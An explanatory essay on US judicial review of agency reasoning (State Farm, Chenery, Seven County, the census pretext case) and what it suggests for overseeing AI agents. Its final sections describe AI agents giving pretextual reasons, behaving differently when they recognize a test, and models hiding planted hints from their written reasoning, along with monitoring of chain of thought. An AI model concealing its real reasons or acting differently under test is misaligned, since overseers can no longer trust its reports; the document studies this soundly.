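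Bazelon's approach would have let courts order extra steps such as cross-examination. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court held that courts may not make agencies follow procedures beyond those the law already requires, a decision the D.C. Bar describes as a veto of his approach. The ruling did not resolve his doubts about judges' competence, but it left judges with little to do about a questionable technical decision except examine the agency's reasoning.

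Shapiro and Murphy find the *Vermont Yankee* ruling rather comical, because by then the lower courts had already transformed rulemaking. Once courts began striking down rules with inadequate explanations, agencies had to write far more than the short statement that the Administrative Procedure Act requires. The line between procedure and reasoning is therefore less firm than the ruling suggests. A court may not order an agency to hold a hearing on an objection, but it can set the rule aside because the agency never addressed the objection.

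### State Farm and the missing airbags

The Supreme Court endorsed this kind of review in a case about car safety. The Department of Transportation had required seat belts in all new cars since the late 1960s, but too few people wore them. The department turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. These were either airbags or automatic belts, which were attached to the door and closed around the passenger. In 1977, after years of proposals and reversals, the department required passive restraints in all new cars by model year 1984 and let manufacturers choose between the two types. Its safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

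NHTSA withdrew the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. It had expected 60% of new cars to have airbags, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them. Most of these belts would be easy to detach and would then give no protection until someone reconnected them. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points. It did not think such an uncertain benefit justified a cost of about $1 billion, and it feared that an expensive failure would turn the public against safety rules. Insurance companies challenged the withdrawal.

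Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, wrote for the Court that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". He listed four signs that a decision is arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
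- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
- The decision is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

An agency decision that no reasonable expert could defend is almost certainly wrong, but one that overlooked something important may still be right, because considering it might not have changed the agency's answer.

NHTSA's finding that people would detach automatic belts was a reason to stop manufacturers from using detachable belts to meet the standard. It was not a reason to drop the standard, because NHTSA still believed that airbags worked. The agency's explanation did not mention the obvious alternative of requiring airbags in every car, and all nine justices agreed that this made the decision arbitrary. They could recognize the omission without knowing anything about crash engineering, which supports Leventhal's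 view of what generalist judges can do.

The manufacturers' association objected that making an agency consider an alternative amounts to dictating its procedure, which *Vermont Yankee* forbids. White answered that the Court was not prescribing any particular procedure, and that agencies need not discuss every conceivable option. Airbags were different because they were already one of the two ways to comply with the rule NHTSA was withdrawing.

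The justices divided 5 to 4 over NHTSA's prediction about detachable belts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual belts. NHTSA gave these results little weight because the surveyed cars would not start unless the belt was fastened, and because their buyers were not typical. White accepted that this was a judgment for the agency, but he faulted NHTSA for ignoring inertia. An automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, and between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time. If one of them reconnected the belt for a single trip, it would protect them on later trips too.

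Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought NHTSA's explanation was adequate, "while by no means a model". The agency had accepted that belt use would probably rise a little and had decided that the gain was not worth the cost. White replied in effect that an agency may act on uncertain evidence but cannot justify a decision just by saying that the evidence is uncertain. It has to explain how its evidence leads to its choice and, generally, why it did not look for more before withdrawing the rule. The justices disagreed about how much explanation is enough, which the four signs do not specify.

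The Court sent the matter back without deciding whether cars should have airbags, and NHTSA remained free to withdraw the rule again if it could justify doing so. Instead, according to a later Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

### Reasons the agency gave at the time

In the Supreme Court, the lawyers defending the withdrawal offered reasons for not requiring airbags, including the difficulty of fitting them in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. White refused to consider these arguments because NHTSA had not made them when it withdrew the rule. He was applying *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), under which a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

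The *Chenery* rule both limits and protects the agency's role. Congress gave the choice to the agency, so a judge who upholds a decision for a new reason is making the agency's choice for it. For the same reason, courts usually remand a decision that is inadequately explained. White noted, however, that courts will uphold a decision with an unclear explanation if they can reasonably work out how the agency reached it.

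Hard-look review can therefore reject a correct decision or uphold a wrong one. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example had refunded the company's March payment for the desks, so the company did owe $18,400 in April. If the manager approved the April invoice without looking at the payment history, her decision was right, but under *Chenery* she could not defend it by pointing to a refund she had never considered. Now suppose there was no refund, and she found the March payment but concluded from an ambiguous delivery note that the company had received two sets of desks. A court would probably uphold her approval. The approval would still be wrong if warehouse records outside her file showed only one delivery, but courts normally consider only the record the decision-maker had.

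### When an error is harmless

Sending the refunded invoice back to the manager would seem pointless, since the company would have to pay what it owed anyway. The Administrative Procedure Act appears to allow for such cases by requiring courts to take "due account" of the rule of prejudicial error. Under that rule, a court in an ordinary civil case leaves a judgment in place if a mistake did not affect the outcome. But judges who apply the rule freely will often end up predicting what an agency would have decided, which *Chenery* forbids.

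For decades the Supreme Court did not reconcile *Chenery* with the harmless-error rule. It applied ordinary harmless-error principles to an agency in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) without mentioning *Chenery*, and it insisted on remand in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023) without mentioning harmless error.

The Supreme Court faced this conflict in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told e-cigarette companies that their plans for keeping products away from minors would be "critical" to their applications. It then rejected applications for flavored products without reading those plans, "for the sake of efficiency". Before the Supreme Court, the FDA did not contest that this was an error. It argued that the error was harmless because it had since read other companies' plans, which it considered materially the same, and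 had rejected those companies' applications too.

The appeals court had held that an error is harmless only if the law would have required the agency to reach the same result anyway. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a unanimous Court, said that this was too strict. A court may also excuse an error that clearly had no bearing on the decision, such as one unsound finding among many sound ones. But he suspected that the FDA's version was too lenient, because it would require a challenger to prove that the error had a substantial bearing on the decision. He quoted Judge Henry Friendly's view that when an agency relies on a bad reason, a court should generally send the decision back even if there is a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result for a different reason. Alito did not define the rule between these positions. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision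 Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) notes that he returned the question to the appeals court with little additional guidance.

The refunded invoice would pass even the strict test, because the company was legally bound to pay, but the FDA's case is harder. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor whose work the Court cited, argues for a fairly forgiving rule in Notice & Comment's *A Small Step to a Better APA*. He thinks the FDA had good grounds to expect the same result, and he doubts that agencies would become careless if courts excused more errors. An official would be foolish to skip a step in the hope that a lawyer could save the decision years later. Officials also have other reasons to do the work properly, such as protecting their credibility.

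Bagley's point about incentives is plausible, but the FDA's later rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. When it set the plans aside, the FDA had already concluded that restrictions on marketing and access could not save an otherwise inadequate application. An agency that holds this view will probably reject later plans whether or not they are any good. Its later decisions are therefore good evidence of what it would have done with these applications, which is the issue in harmless-error review, but much weaker evidence that rejecting them was right.

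The companies also pointed to an internal memo that had called the absence of certain long-term studies a "fatal flaw" in an application. The FDA had replaced the memo and said it had not relied on it, and the Court accepted that statement under the presumption of regularity. Courts applying hard-look review examine the reasons an agency gives but seldom examine whether the agency actually acted for those reasons.

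### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires less of agencies than the car safety law did. Before a federal agency approves a major project, it must publish a statement of the significant environmental effects and the feasible alternatives. The Act does not specify how much weight the agency must give them. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in a national forest. The Supreme Court held that the Act forbids uninformed action but not unwise action. The Forest Service had to discuss how the developer might reduce the damage, but it did not have to ensure that anyone carried out those measures. An agency can describe the harm accurately, decide that other benefits outweigh it, and still comply with the Act.

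Courts still had to decide how much information was enough. The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) concerned a proposed 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal board that approves railroads wrote an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages. The board noted that the line could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast but did not fully analyze those effects. The appeals court canceled the board's approval because of this gap.

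The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". He deferred to the board because how much detail is useful depends mostly on facts, which an agency knows better than a court does, and because drilling and refining would be separate projects that the board had no power to regulate. He also blamed intrusive review by some courts for delays and ever longer statements. He told judges to accept an agency's choices about a statement's scope and detail if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The other three justices agreed only with the result. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the decision clarified the existing standard, modified it or created a new one.

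The board and NHTSA had both left something out, but the oil wells and refineries were outside the board's control, while airbags were part of the rule NHTSA was withdrawing. The board had also mentioned the wells and refineries and explained why it went no further, whereas NHTSA had said nothing about requiring airbags. An agency is in a much stronger position if it explains why it stopped looking than if it never raises the question.

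Under *Seven County*, a court also need not cancel a project because its environmental statement is inadequate, unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. This is more forgiving than Friendly's rule, under which the court would usually send the decision back to the agency. Kavanaugh justified the difference by treating the statement as only one input to the decision. The final approval must still be reasonable and reasonably explained. But if nobody has studied the missing facts, a court will find it hard to show that they might have changed the agency's decision.

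### Whether courts should ask for less

Some scholars think *State Farm* encourages courts to expect too much. *Thin Rationality Review* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2016) argues that a rational agency may have good reasons to decide without comparing every option or resolving every uncertainty, because agencies are short of time, information and money. Suppose the evidence can't show which of two limits on a chemical is better, and finding out would take five years. Choosing either limit is arbitrary in one sense, but the agency can sensibly pick one now because five years without a limit would be worse than either. Gersen and Vermeule call this a second-order reason, meaning a reason for deciding in a certain way when the agency can't establish which option is best.

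Gersen and Vermeule also argue that experts cannot always explain what they know. An experienced engineer may recognize a dangerous design but be unable to explain every step of that judgment to someone outside the field. If courts insist on a full explanation, they may get a distorted version of the expert's real reasons, or reject a sound decision because the expert could not put it into words. Gersen and Vermeule would require only that an agency act on reasons, including second-order ones. An agency would lose only if it could not justify its action even as a response to the limits on what it could find out.

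They believe the Supreme Court already comes close to this. From its 1982 term onward, the Court decided 64 challenges to agency decisions as arbitrary on the merits, and agencies won 59 of them, or 92%. In their view, the typical case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which the Court decided in the same term as *State Farm*. Nuclear regulators had assumed, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored waste would have no significant effect on the environment. Bazelon's court struck down this assumption as arbitrary, but the Supreme Court reversed, saying that judges must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

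Like any approval rate, the 92% figure doesn't show how many of the decisions should have been upheld. The Supreme Court also chooses its cases, and it may often take them to correct a lower court that was too strict. Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge this selection problem, and also that agencies have done less well in the Washington appeals court, where the data are sketchy. Their count is good evidence that agencies seldom lose on this ground in the Supreme Court, but weak evidence of how closely other courts examine agencies' reasoning.

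One argument against thin review is Leventhal's point that courts accept broad grants of power to agencies because someone will check how agencies use that power. White made a similar point in *State Farm* by quoting an older warning that, without strict requirements, expertise "can become a monster which rules with no practical limits on its discretion". Experts may also know things they can't put into words, but a judge can't tell whether an engineer who can't explain a conclusion is right. Deferring to that engineer is reasonable only if there is other evidence that the agency's experts are usually right, such as a verified record of past predictions.

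Gersen and Vermeule can fairly reply that their test still requires an agency to have a reason. They do not object to the *State Farm* decision itself, only to the broader demands that lawyers and lower courts have read into it. NHTSA wrote nothing about an airbags-only rule. If it had written that studying one would take too long, a court might have accepted that under thin review. The approaches would differ more over detachable belts, where NHTSA gave a reason but five justices found it inadequate.

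Shapiro and Murphy propose instead that courts let an agency defend a rule with reasons it did not give at the time, as long as those reasons rest on information that was open to public comment during the rulemaking. At present, they argue, agencies write exhaustive explanations to anticipate any question a judge might ask years later, and courts strike down reasonable rules over gaps that the agency could easily fill. They point out that a later justification can already save a poorly explained rule, because courts sometimes leave such a rule in force while the agency repairs the explanation. Under their proposal, the arguments about small cars and public backlash might have counted in *State Farm* if the public had been able to comment on the information behind them.

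A reason offered after the agency acts can be as good a guide to whether the rule is right as one given at the time, because an argument's soundness does not depend on when someone thought of it. But a later reason is not evidence that the agency considered the matter before acting, and public access to the information does not show that officials weighed it. A lawyer defending a rule will also keep looking until they find some justification, whether the rule is good or bad. A court that accepts later reasons has to rely more on its own view of whether they are sound, and in technical cases that is the judgment Bazelon thought courts were least able to make.

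## What hard-look review did to agency decisions, and what carries over to AI

Bazelon and Leventhal disagreed about how courts should review agencies, but both thought review could improve agencies' decisions. An ideal test would compare decisions made with and without the prospect of review, and score each against an independent judgment of what was right. None of the main studies does this, partly because many regulatory questions have several defensible answers. Researchers have instead tracked what agencies did after losing in court, which rules courts upheld, and how thoroughly agencies analyzed their options.

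### What agencies did after a remand

When a court sends a decision back, the agency can change it, defend it with better reasons, or do nothing. *To the Chevron Station* (Schuck and Elliott, 1990) used federal appeals court cases from between 1965 and 1985 to test lawyers' usual assumption that the court's ruling controls what happens next. In about 40% of the remanded cases, the challengers eventually won major changes in the agency's position. According to a later summary by the law professor Wendy Wagner, agencies had not addressed about 10% of the remanded rules five years after the court's decision.

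The 40% figure measures what challengers gained, not whether decisions improved. A factory owner who wins a looser pollution limit gains a major change whether or not the looser limit is right. Some agencies would have changed course even without the court, for example after an election.

Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* examined remands under hard-look review in the federal appeals court in Washington from 1985 to 1995, and concluded that this review generally did not significantly impede agencies' policy goals. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an agency can make a major concession and still achieve most of what it set out to do. But Jordan's result doesn't show whether the policies that agencies went on with were sound but badly explained, or were bad policies that the remands failed to correct.

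The remand in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) changed the agency's explanation but not its decision. The Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered cost when it decided whether to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. The EPA's analysis had put the cost at $9.6 billion a year, but the agency had said the analysis played no part in its decision. The appeals court kept the rule in force while the EPA reconsidered. Most of the power companies that had sued asked for this because they had already invested in pollution controls. Daugirdas, in *Evaluating Remand Without Vacatur*, considers this remedy most justified when canceling a rule would be very costly. Within a year the EPA reissued the rule, relying on cost data it already had.

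Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, suspect that this freedom is typical. They think an agency has almost as much discretion after a remand as it had before, unless the court gives a specific order that it can enforce, but they leave this hypothesis for others to test.

### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

Wagner (2012), in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, examined all 90 of the EPA's emission standards for toxic air pollutants, which cover industries from boat building to cement. Courts ruled on seven of them, or 8%. Environmental groups brought six of the seven cases and won five.

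These victories achieved little at first. Courts sent five rules back for repair, including one that industry had challenged. When Wagner wrote, the EPA had repaired only the rule for cement kilns, and that had taken ten years. The agency's first revised proposal drew more than 1,700 comments, and it withdrew most of the resulting rule after both industry and environmental groups objected. Its second attempt drew another 3,000 comments. The court had canceled three of the other rules outright, so no federal limit applied to those industries while the EPA worked on replacements. For several years, the public had less protection because the environmental groups had won than it would have had under the flawed rules.

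The court's rulings also affected other rules less than one might expect. In 2000 the court held that the EPA could not decline to set a limit for a listed pollutant just because no company was controlling it yet. The EPA again declined to set limits for that reason in two later rules, and both were in court in 2007. By then, the EPA had completed about 90% of the standards.

Some of this delay may reflect sensible priorities, because the EPA also faced legal deadlines for new standards, while most of the remands had none. The study is also better evidence about courts' power to correct an agency than about hard-look review in particular. Of the ten points that environmental groups won, eight concerned what the statute allowed, and only two concerned the EPA's evidence or explanation.

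### Better analysis and success in court

For major rules, presidents have long required most agencies to prepare a regulatory impact analysis, which examines the problem, the alternatives, and the costs and benefits. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2024) tested whether a better analysis helps a rule survive in court (*Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*). They used 126 major regulations proposed between 2008 and 2013, whose analyses trained evaluators had scored from 0 to 20. Courts later struck down at least part of 23 of the rules, or 18%.

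Across all 126 rules, the quality of the analysis made no detectable difference to whether the agency lost in court. It mattered only for the 53 rules where the agency had explained how the analysis affected its decision. Among these, each additional point in the quality score was associated with a drop of 3.7 percentage points in the chance of losing. When the analysis was very poor, scoring five or less, explaining its role made a loss more likely.

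Judges therefore seem to examine an analysis mainly when the agency relies on it, which gives an agency with a poor analysis a reason not to mention it. However, the estimate depends on only 23 overturned rules and adjusts for about 20 other factors, so a few different outcomes could change it considerably. The study also counts rules that nobody challenged as having survived in court. The sample includes annual limits on hunting migratory birds, which are seldom controversial.

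Success rates may also be a poor guide to how strictly courts review agencies. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) found no consistent link between how much deference courts owed agencies and how often agencies won. One possible reason is that agencies avoid risky rules when courts are strict and attempt more of them when courts are lenient, which could keep their success rate much the same.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, provides better evidence of how losing in court affects an agency. Between 2005 and 2011, the appeals court in Washington rejected three of its rules, largely because of gaps in their economic analysis. One would have made companies include shareholders' nominees in the voting materials they send to investors. The court found, among other faults, that the SEC had not estimated companies' costs and had used inconsistent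 figures for how often shareholders would nominate candidates.

In 2012 the SEC told its staff to involve economists from the start of each rulemaking. The agency had 30 financial economists with doctorates in 2011 and 73 in 2015. Ellig (2016), in *Improvements in SEC Economic Analysis since Business Roundtable*, compared seven rules from before the change with seven from after it.

| Average score | Before 2012 | After 2012 |
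|---|---|---|
| Whole analysis (out of 20) | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Explaining the problem (out of 5) | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Alternatives (out of 5) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Benefits (out of 5) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Costs (out of 5) | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Saying how the analysis was used (out of 5) | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Choosing the option with the greatest net benefit, or explaining why not (out of 5) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The improvement is large for so small a sample, and it brought the SEC's analysis up to the level of other federal agencies' analysis of financial rules. The courts probably deserve much of the credit, although the SEC was also responding to criticism from Congress, the Government Accountability Office and its own inspector general. One person graded all 14 rules and could probably tell which ones came later.

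These scores measure the analysis, and a well-analyzed rule can still be a bad one. The last row is the closest to the decision, and it hardly changed. Ellig explains that the SEC rarely quantified enough of the benefits to compare its options. The SEC did say more often that it had used its analysis to discard unpromising alternatives. If that is true, some of its decisions probably improved, but the scores record only the agency's claims.

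### The ossification debate

Critics of hard-look review say it makes rulemaking slow and defensive, a problem they call ossification. Seidenfeld (1997) explains the argument in *Demystifying Deossification*. An agency can't predict which objections a court will take seriously, so it prepares detailed answers to all of them, even ones its staff consider ridiculous. Each rule then takes so much work that the agency makes fewer rules.

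The agency may also turn to methods that involve less public participation. It can issue a policy statement without asking for comments, and companies often comply to avoid trouble. Seidenfeld also cites research on how NHTSA, the agency in the airbag case, turned to recalling cars after its attempts to make rules failed.

The evidence for a general slowdown is weak. Carrigan and colleagues note that empirical tests of the theory have tended not to find the expected effects. Pierce, in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, conceded that he had described the problem too broadly and limited the claim to rules involving high-stakes controversies. This narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test by counting rules, because routine rules can hide a slowdown in the contested ones. Counts also omit rules that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose.

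The fine-particle standard that Caputo uses as an example was one of these contested rules. Changing one number, the annual limit, took the EPA three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. The EPA estimated that lowering the limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032, so three years of work could be worthwhile if it led to a better limit. If the EPA could have reached the same limit a year earlier, the delay probably led to more early deaths. We can't tell from these totals how much time the EPA spent choosing the number and how much it spent protecting it against lawsuits.

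Caputo sees the example as part of a "capability-accountability trap." Government needs expertise to deal with complex technology, but that expertise also makes government hard to oversee. Procedural requirements restore some oversight, but as they accumulate, they slow government down and become hard to understand too.

Nicholas Bagley, the law professor who favors a forgiving rule on harmless errors, criticizes procedure more broadly in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He doubts two claims that administrative lawyers often make, that procedure makes agencies legitimate and that it protects them from capture by the industries they regulate. He argues that an agency's legitimacy also depends on doing its job competently and promptly, and that well-funded companies can exploit extra steps more easily than the public can. Procedure also favors the status quo, because an agency usually has to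 go through more of it to act than to do nothing. He doesn't want to abolish procedure, but he thinks lawyers should stop assuming that more of it is better.

Wagner's study supports part of this. Industry took part in making the air-pollution rules far more than environmental groups did, and 85% of the changes the EPA made between the proposed and final versions weakened the rules. Some of those changes may have corrected real mistakes, but the pattern is what we would expect if Bagley is right.

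Defenders of procedure can point out that lawsuits also force agencies to act. Groups sued over missed deadlines for more than 70% of the same air-pollution rules, and every suit led to a court-approved schedule. Courts also don't seem to favor less regulation when they review economic analysis. Mercatus Center's *Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis* reports that appeals courts sided with the agency in 57% of the cases it covers. In 56% of the cases that agencies lost, the court implied that the flawed analysis had led to too little regulation. These figures suggest that review doesn't only obstruct, though they don't include the rules that agencies never attempt, which are Bagley's concern.

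Another defense of procedure doesn't depend on results. As Mashaw argued about hearings, people may be entitled to have an official listen to them and answer them even if the outcome stays the same. That is a good reason to let people comment on a rule that affects them, but a much weaker reason to write a 200-page preamble that few of them will read.

### Caputo's comparison of agencies with AI

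In his 2025 paper, Caputo applies administrative law to the question of when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. He starts from the idea that agencies and AI systems may both know more than their overseers and pursue goals their overseers did not intend. An agency's aims can diverge from its public purpose, for example, if the industry it regulates gains influence over it.

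He argues that required procedures can partly substitute for understanding, as they do when judges review agencies. If AI systems also had to give reasons and follow an established process, people would have at least a partial guarantee that the decisions were acceptable. For example, an AI system that decides how a company divides its limited resources for safety testing would have to explain the allocation, and a person would have to approve any very large change.

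Caputo also suggests that the guarantee could eventually be stronger for AI than for agencies, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning. He calls the whole analysis preliminary and acknowledges that administrative law fits AI poorly in many areas.

The studies of agencies support only a modest version of this argument. They provide good evidence that requiring an agency to give reasons can improve its analysis, but little direct evidence that its decisions improve. At the SEC, the analysis also improved because the agency hired economists and involved them earlier. Telling an AI agent to add a section on alternatives brings in no new expertise. It could still help the agent find an alternative it would otherwise have missed, but an organization would need to measure whether that happens.

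A long, careful explanation is also weaker evidence of effort when a language model writes it, because a model can produce a 200-page preamble in minutes, while an agency needs many hours of staff time. Required explanations are therefore unlikely to slow an AI agent down the way critics say they slow agencies. Most of the extra work will fall to the people who have to read them, and people who oversee AI agents already have more to review than they can manage.

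### Speed and volume

An AI agent that pays bills or decides claims is more like an agency deciding individual applications for benefits than like the EPA writing a rule. Walker and Saywell (2019) point out that the vast majority of decisions in these high-volume systems never reach a federal court. They argue that courts can still improve the system as a whole, because each remand is a chance to alert the agency to a recurring problem.

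Veterans' benefits show how this can fail. The federal court for veterans' appeals doesn't decide the merits in about 80% of the cases it remands. Over decades, this practice has greatly increased delays and repeat remands, but the benefits board grants claims at the same rate as before. The remands also had little connection with changes in the outcomes of individual appeals, which suggests that the unchanged rate isn't hiding new grants offset by new refusals.

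For an organization with many agents, sending back a single action is worthwhile mainly if it leads to a change that covers similar ones. The manager in the earlier example saves the company $18,400 by refusing the duplicate invoice. If she also has the company cap total payments against each purchase order, she prevents the next duplicate too. Such corrections can spread faster through software than through an agency. The EPA repeated a legal error for years after a court had rejected it, while a company could add a check to all its agents' payments in a day.

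Agents' speed also limits what review can do after they act. A court can suspend a rule before most companies have complied with it, but an agent may have deleted a file or sent a payment before anyone reads its reasons. Reviewers therefore have to examine irreversible actions beforehand.

### Who brings the challenge

Courts review a rule only when someone challenges it. Insurance companies brought the airbag case, and Ethyl and other companies brought the lead case. These challengers had a stake in the result and enough money and knowledge to look for weak points in a long record. Wagner's study suggests how a lack of money limits other groups with a stake. Environmental groups commented on fewer than half of the 90 air-pollution rules. A lawyer who worked on the cases told Wagner that scarce resources largely determined which rules the groups challenged, and that the groups were not satisfied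 with the rules they left unchallenged.

Many of an AI agent's actions have no challenger. A supplier paid twice for the same desks has little reason to complain. If an agent decides benefit claims, people may appeal wrongful refusals, but hardly anyone will appeal a payment they should not have received. An organization that relies on appeals to find errors will therefore find mostly wrongful refusals, and if it adjusts the agent to reduce them, it may make wrongful payments more common.

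The organization could appoint an opponent, such as a second agent whose only task is to find reasons to refuse. This would imitate one useful feature of litigation, having someone look for flaws. But like any second reviewer, the opponent would help only if it made different errors from the first agent.

### Running the decision again

Reviewers of an AI agent can repeat its decision with one fact changed, which courts can't do with an agency's decision. In the e-cigarette case, nobody could rerun the FDA's decision with the companies' marketing plans included. If an AI agent had made the decision, a reviewer could have restored the original files, added the plans and run the agent again.

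Suppose the company wants to know whether its purchasing agent takes past payments into account. A reviewer disables transfers and runs the April invoice 20 times without the March payment in the file and 20 times with it. She repeats each test because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If the agent asks to pay in 19 of the runs without the record and only one of the runs with it, the missing record was probably the problem, and the company should supply it in the future. If the agent asks to pay 19 times in both sets, supplying the record won't be enough, and the company needs a rule that blocks the payment. The reviewer could also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the supplier's name, and see whether the agent's answer changes.

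For this to work, the company must have saved everything the agent received, and the same version of the model must still be available. If the company rents the model from a developer, the developer may have since replaced it. The agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Reruns show which facts affect a decision, but not whether the agent weighs them correctly. For example, an agent that refuses every invoice from a supplier it has paid before would pass the test for duplicates but also refuse many genuine invoices.

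Past remands suggest how a reviewer should send back an AI agent's decision. After *Michigan v. EPA*, the EPA kept the same rule and explained it better. An AI agent can do the same within seconds if the reviewer tells it only that its reasons were inadequate. The reviewer will learn more by giving the missing facts to a fresh copy of the agent that hasn't seen the earlier answer.

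## Whether an AI system's stated reasons are its real ones

If an AI agent can write better reasons within seconds and keep the same decision, its first reasons may not have led to that decision either. The agent may have decided some other way and then written whatever would support the decision.

How much it matters whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones depends on what the reader uses them for. If an agent reports that two invoices add up to $36,800, anyone can check the sum, so it doesn't matter how the agent reached it. Readers can seldom check an explanation so completely. A manager who reads that a supplier "has a reliable delivery record" will usually assume that the agent looked at the record and would have decided differently if it had been bad. That assumption is false if the record had no influence on the decision. An agent that can explain any payment equally well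 will also do so for the wrong ones, so its explanation doesn't assure her that the payment is right.

### A contrived reason for a census question

In American law, a pretext is a stated reason that conceals the real one. Courts seldom look for pretext because of the presumption of regularity. The best-known exception is the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

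Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question because it wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. But Courthouse News reports that Ross had been looking into the question long before that request, and that his department had tried hard to get the Justice Department, or any other willing agency, to make it. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the evidence "tells a story that does not match the explanation", and the Supreme Court sent the decision back by 5 votes to 4.

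Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a law firm's summary, describes the stated reason as reasonable and reasonably explained, yet contrived. A judge who read only the explanation would have had little reason to object. Dates and internal communications revealed the problem. Roberts left open the possibility that the department could still justify the citizenship question, but the 2020 census went ahead without it.

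The ruling is narrow. Steptoe's *Supreme Court agrees with Judge Furman that census citizenship question was added* quotes the opinion, in which Roberts wrote that an agency typically has unstated reasons as well as stated ones, but that the only stated reason in this case appeared to be contrived. The dissenting justices still objected that the decision would let challengers attack agencies for pretext alone, according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*.

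Roberts's distinction is useful for AI agents too. So many things influence a language model's output that no short explanation could list them all. A more realistic question is whether the stated reason made a difference to the output.

### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Researchers can test whether the stated reasons are the real ones by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 publicly downloadable models of this kind on 498 multiple-choice questions.

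Each model answered a question twice, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another AI model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
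| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better. The models mentioned illicit information more often than social pressure. If a purchasing agent behaves the same way, it would be more likely to mention a leaked password in its reasoning than the manager's apparent wish to have the invoice paid.

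The percentages depend heavily on the method. When Young used a different procedure to judge the same responses, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in an earlier study, possibly because the earlier study used less explicit hints and stricter criteria. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some answers may have switched by chance, which would make the models look less forthcoming than they were. Still, every model failed to mention the hint in a substantial share of cases.

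Final answers mentioned the hints much less often than the reasoning did. In a cruder keyword test, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning mentioned the hint, and in 0.5%, only the final answer did. This gap doesn't necessarily mean concealment, because a short answer has less room for detail and a keyword can appear without any admission of influence. But an overseer who reads only the agent's final explanation will miss most of the available evidence, so an organization should save the reasoning too.

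According to *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Anthropic has reported that its recent models use planted clues much less often, which makes these tests less informative. A model that ignores a clue, such as a professor's opinion, is behaving well, but this doesn't show whether its reasoning would reveal an influence that did sway it. The post argues that the tests still mostly work.

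### What written reasoning can still reveal

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, thinks these results have led people to dismiss written reasoning too quickly. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* compares this reasoning to a scratchpad that a model uses for work that takes memory or planning, and a scratchpad can be worth reading even if it doesn't record every influence on the model's answer.

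METR tested this with questions that models could answer only by using a clue. When a clue was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning almost always gave an automated monitor enough information to detect the clue, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found a similar pattern in two older models, which mentioned hints in the form of equations far more often than hints that gave the answer. Young's hints all gave the answer, so they were the kind a model can most easily use without mentioning.

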